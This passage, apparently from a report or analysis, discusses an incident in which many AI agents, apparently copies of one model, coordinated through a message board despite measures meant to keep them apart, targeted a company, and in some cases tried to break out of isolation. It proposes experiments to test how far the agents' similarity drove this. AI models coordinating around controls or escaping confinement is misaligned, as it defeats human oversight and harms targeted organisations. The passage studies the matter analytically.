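The incident was small by the usual measures, since hundreds of attackers targeted one company. It matters more as evidence that agents can coordinate despite measures meant to keep them apart. Testing how much the agents' similarity contributed would require rerunning the exercises without the message board, and then with the board but with agents from several developers. If most of the isolated agents still tried to break out, the danger would lie in the model itself, and separating the copies more carefully would not be enough.
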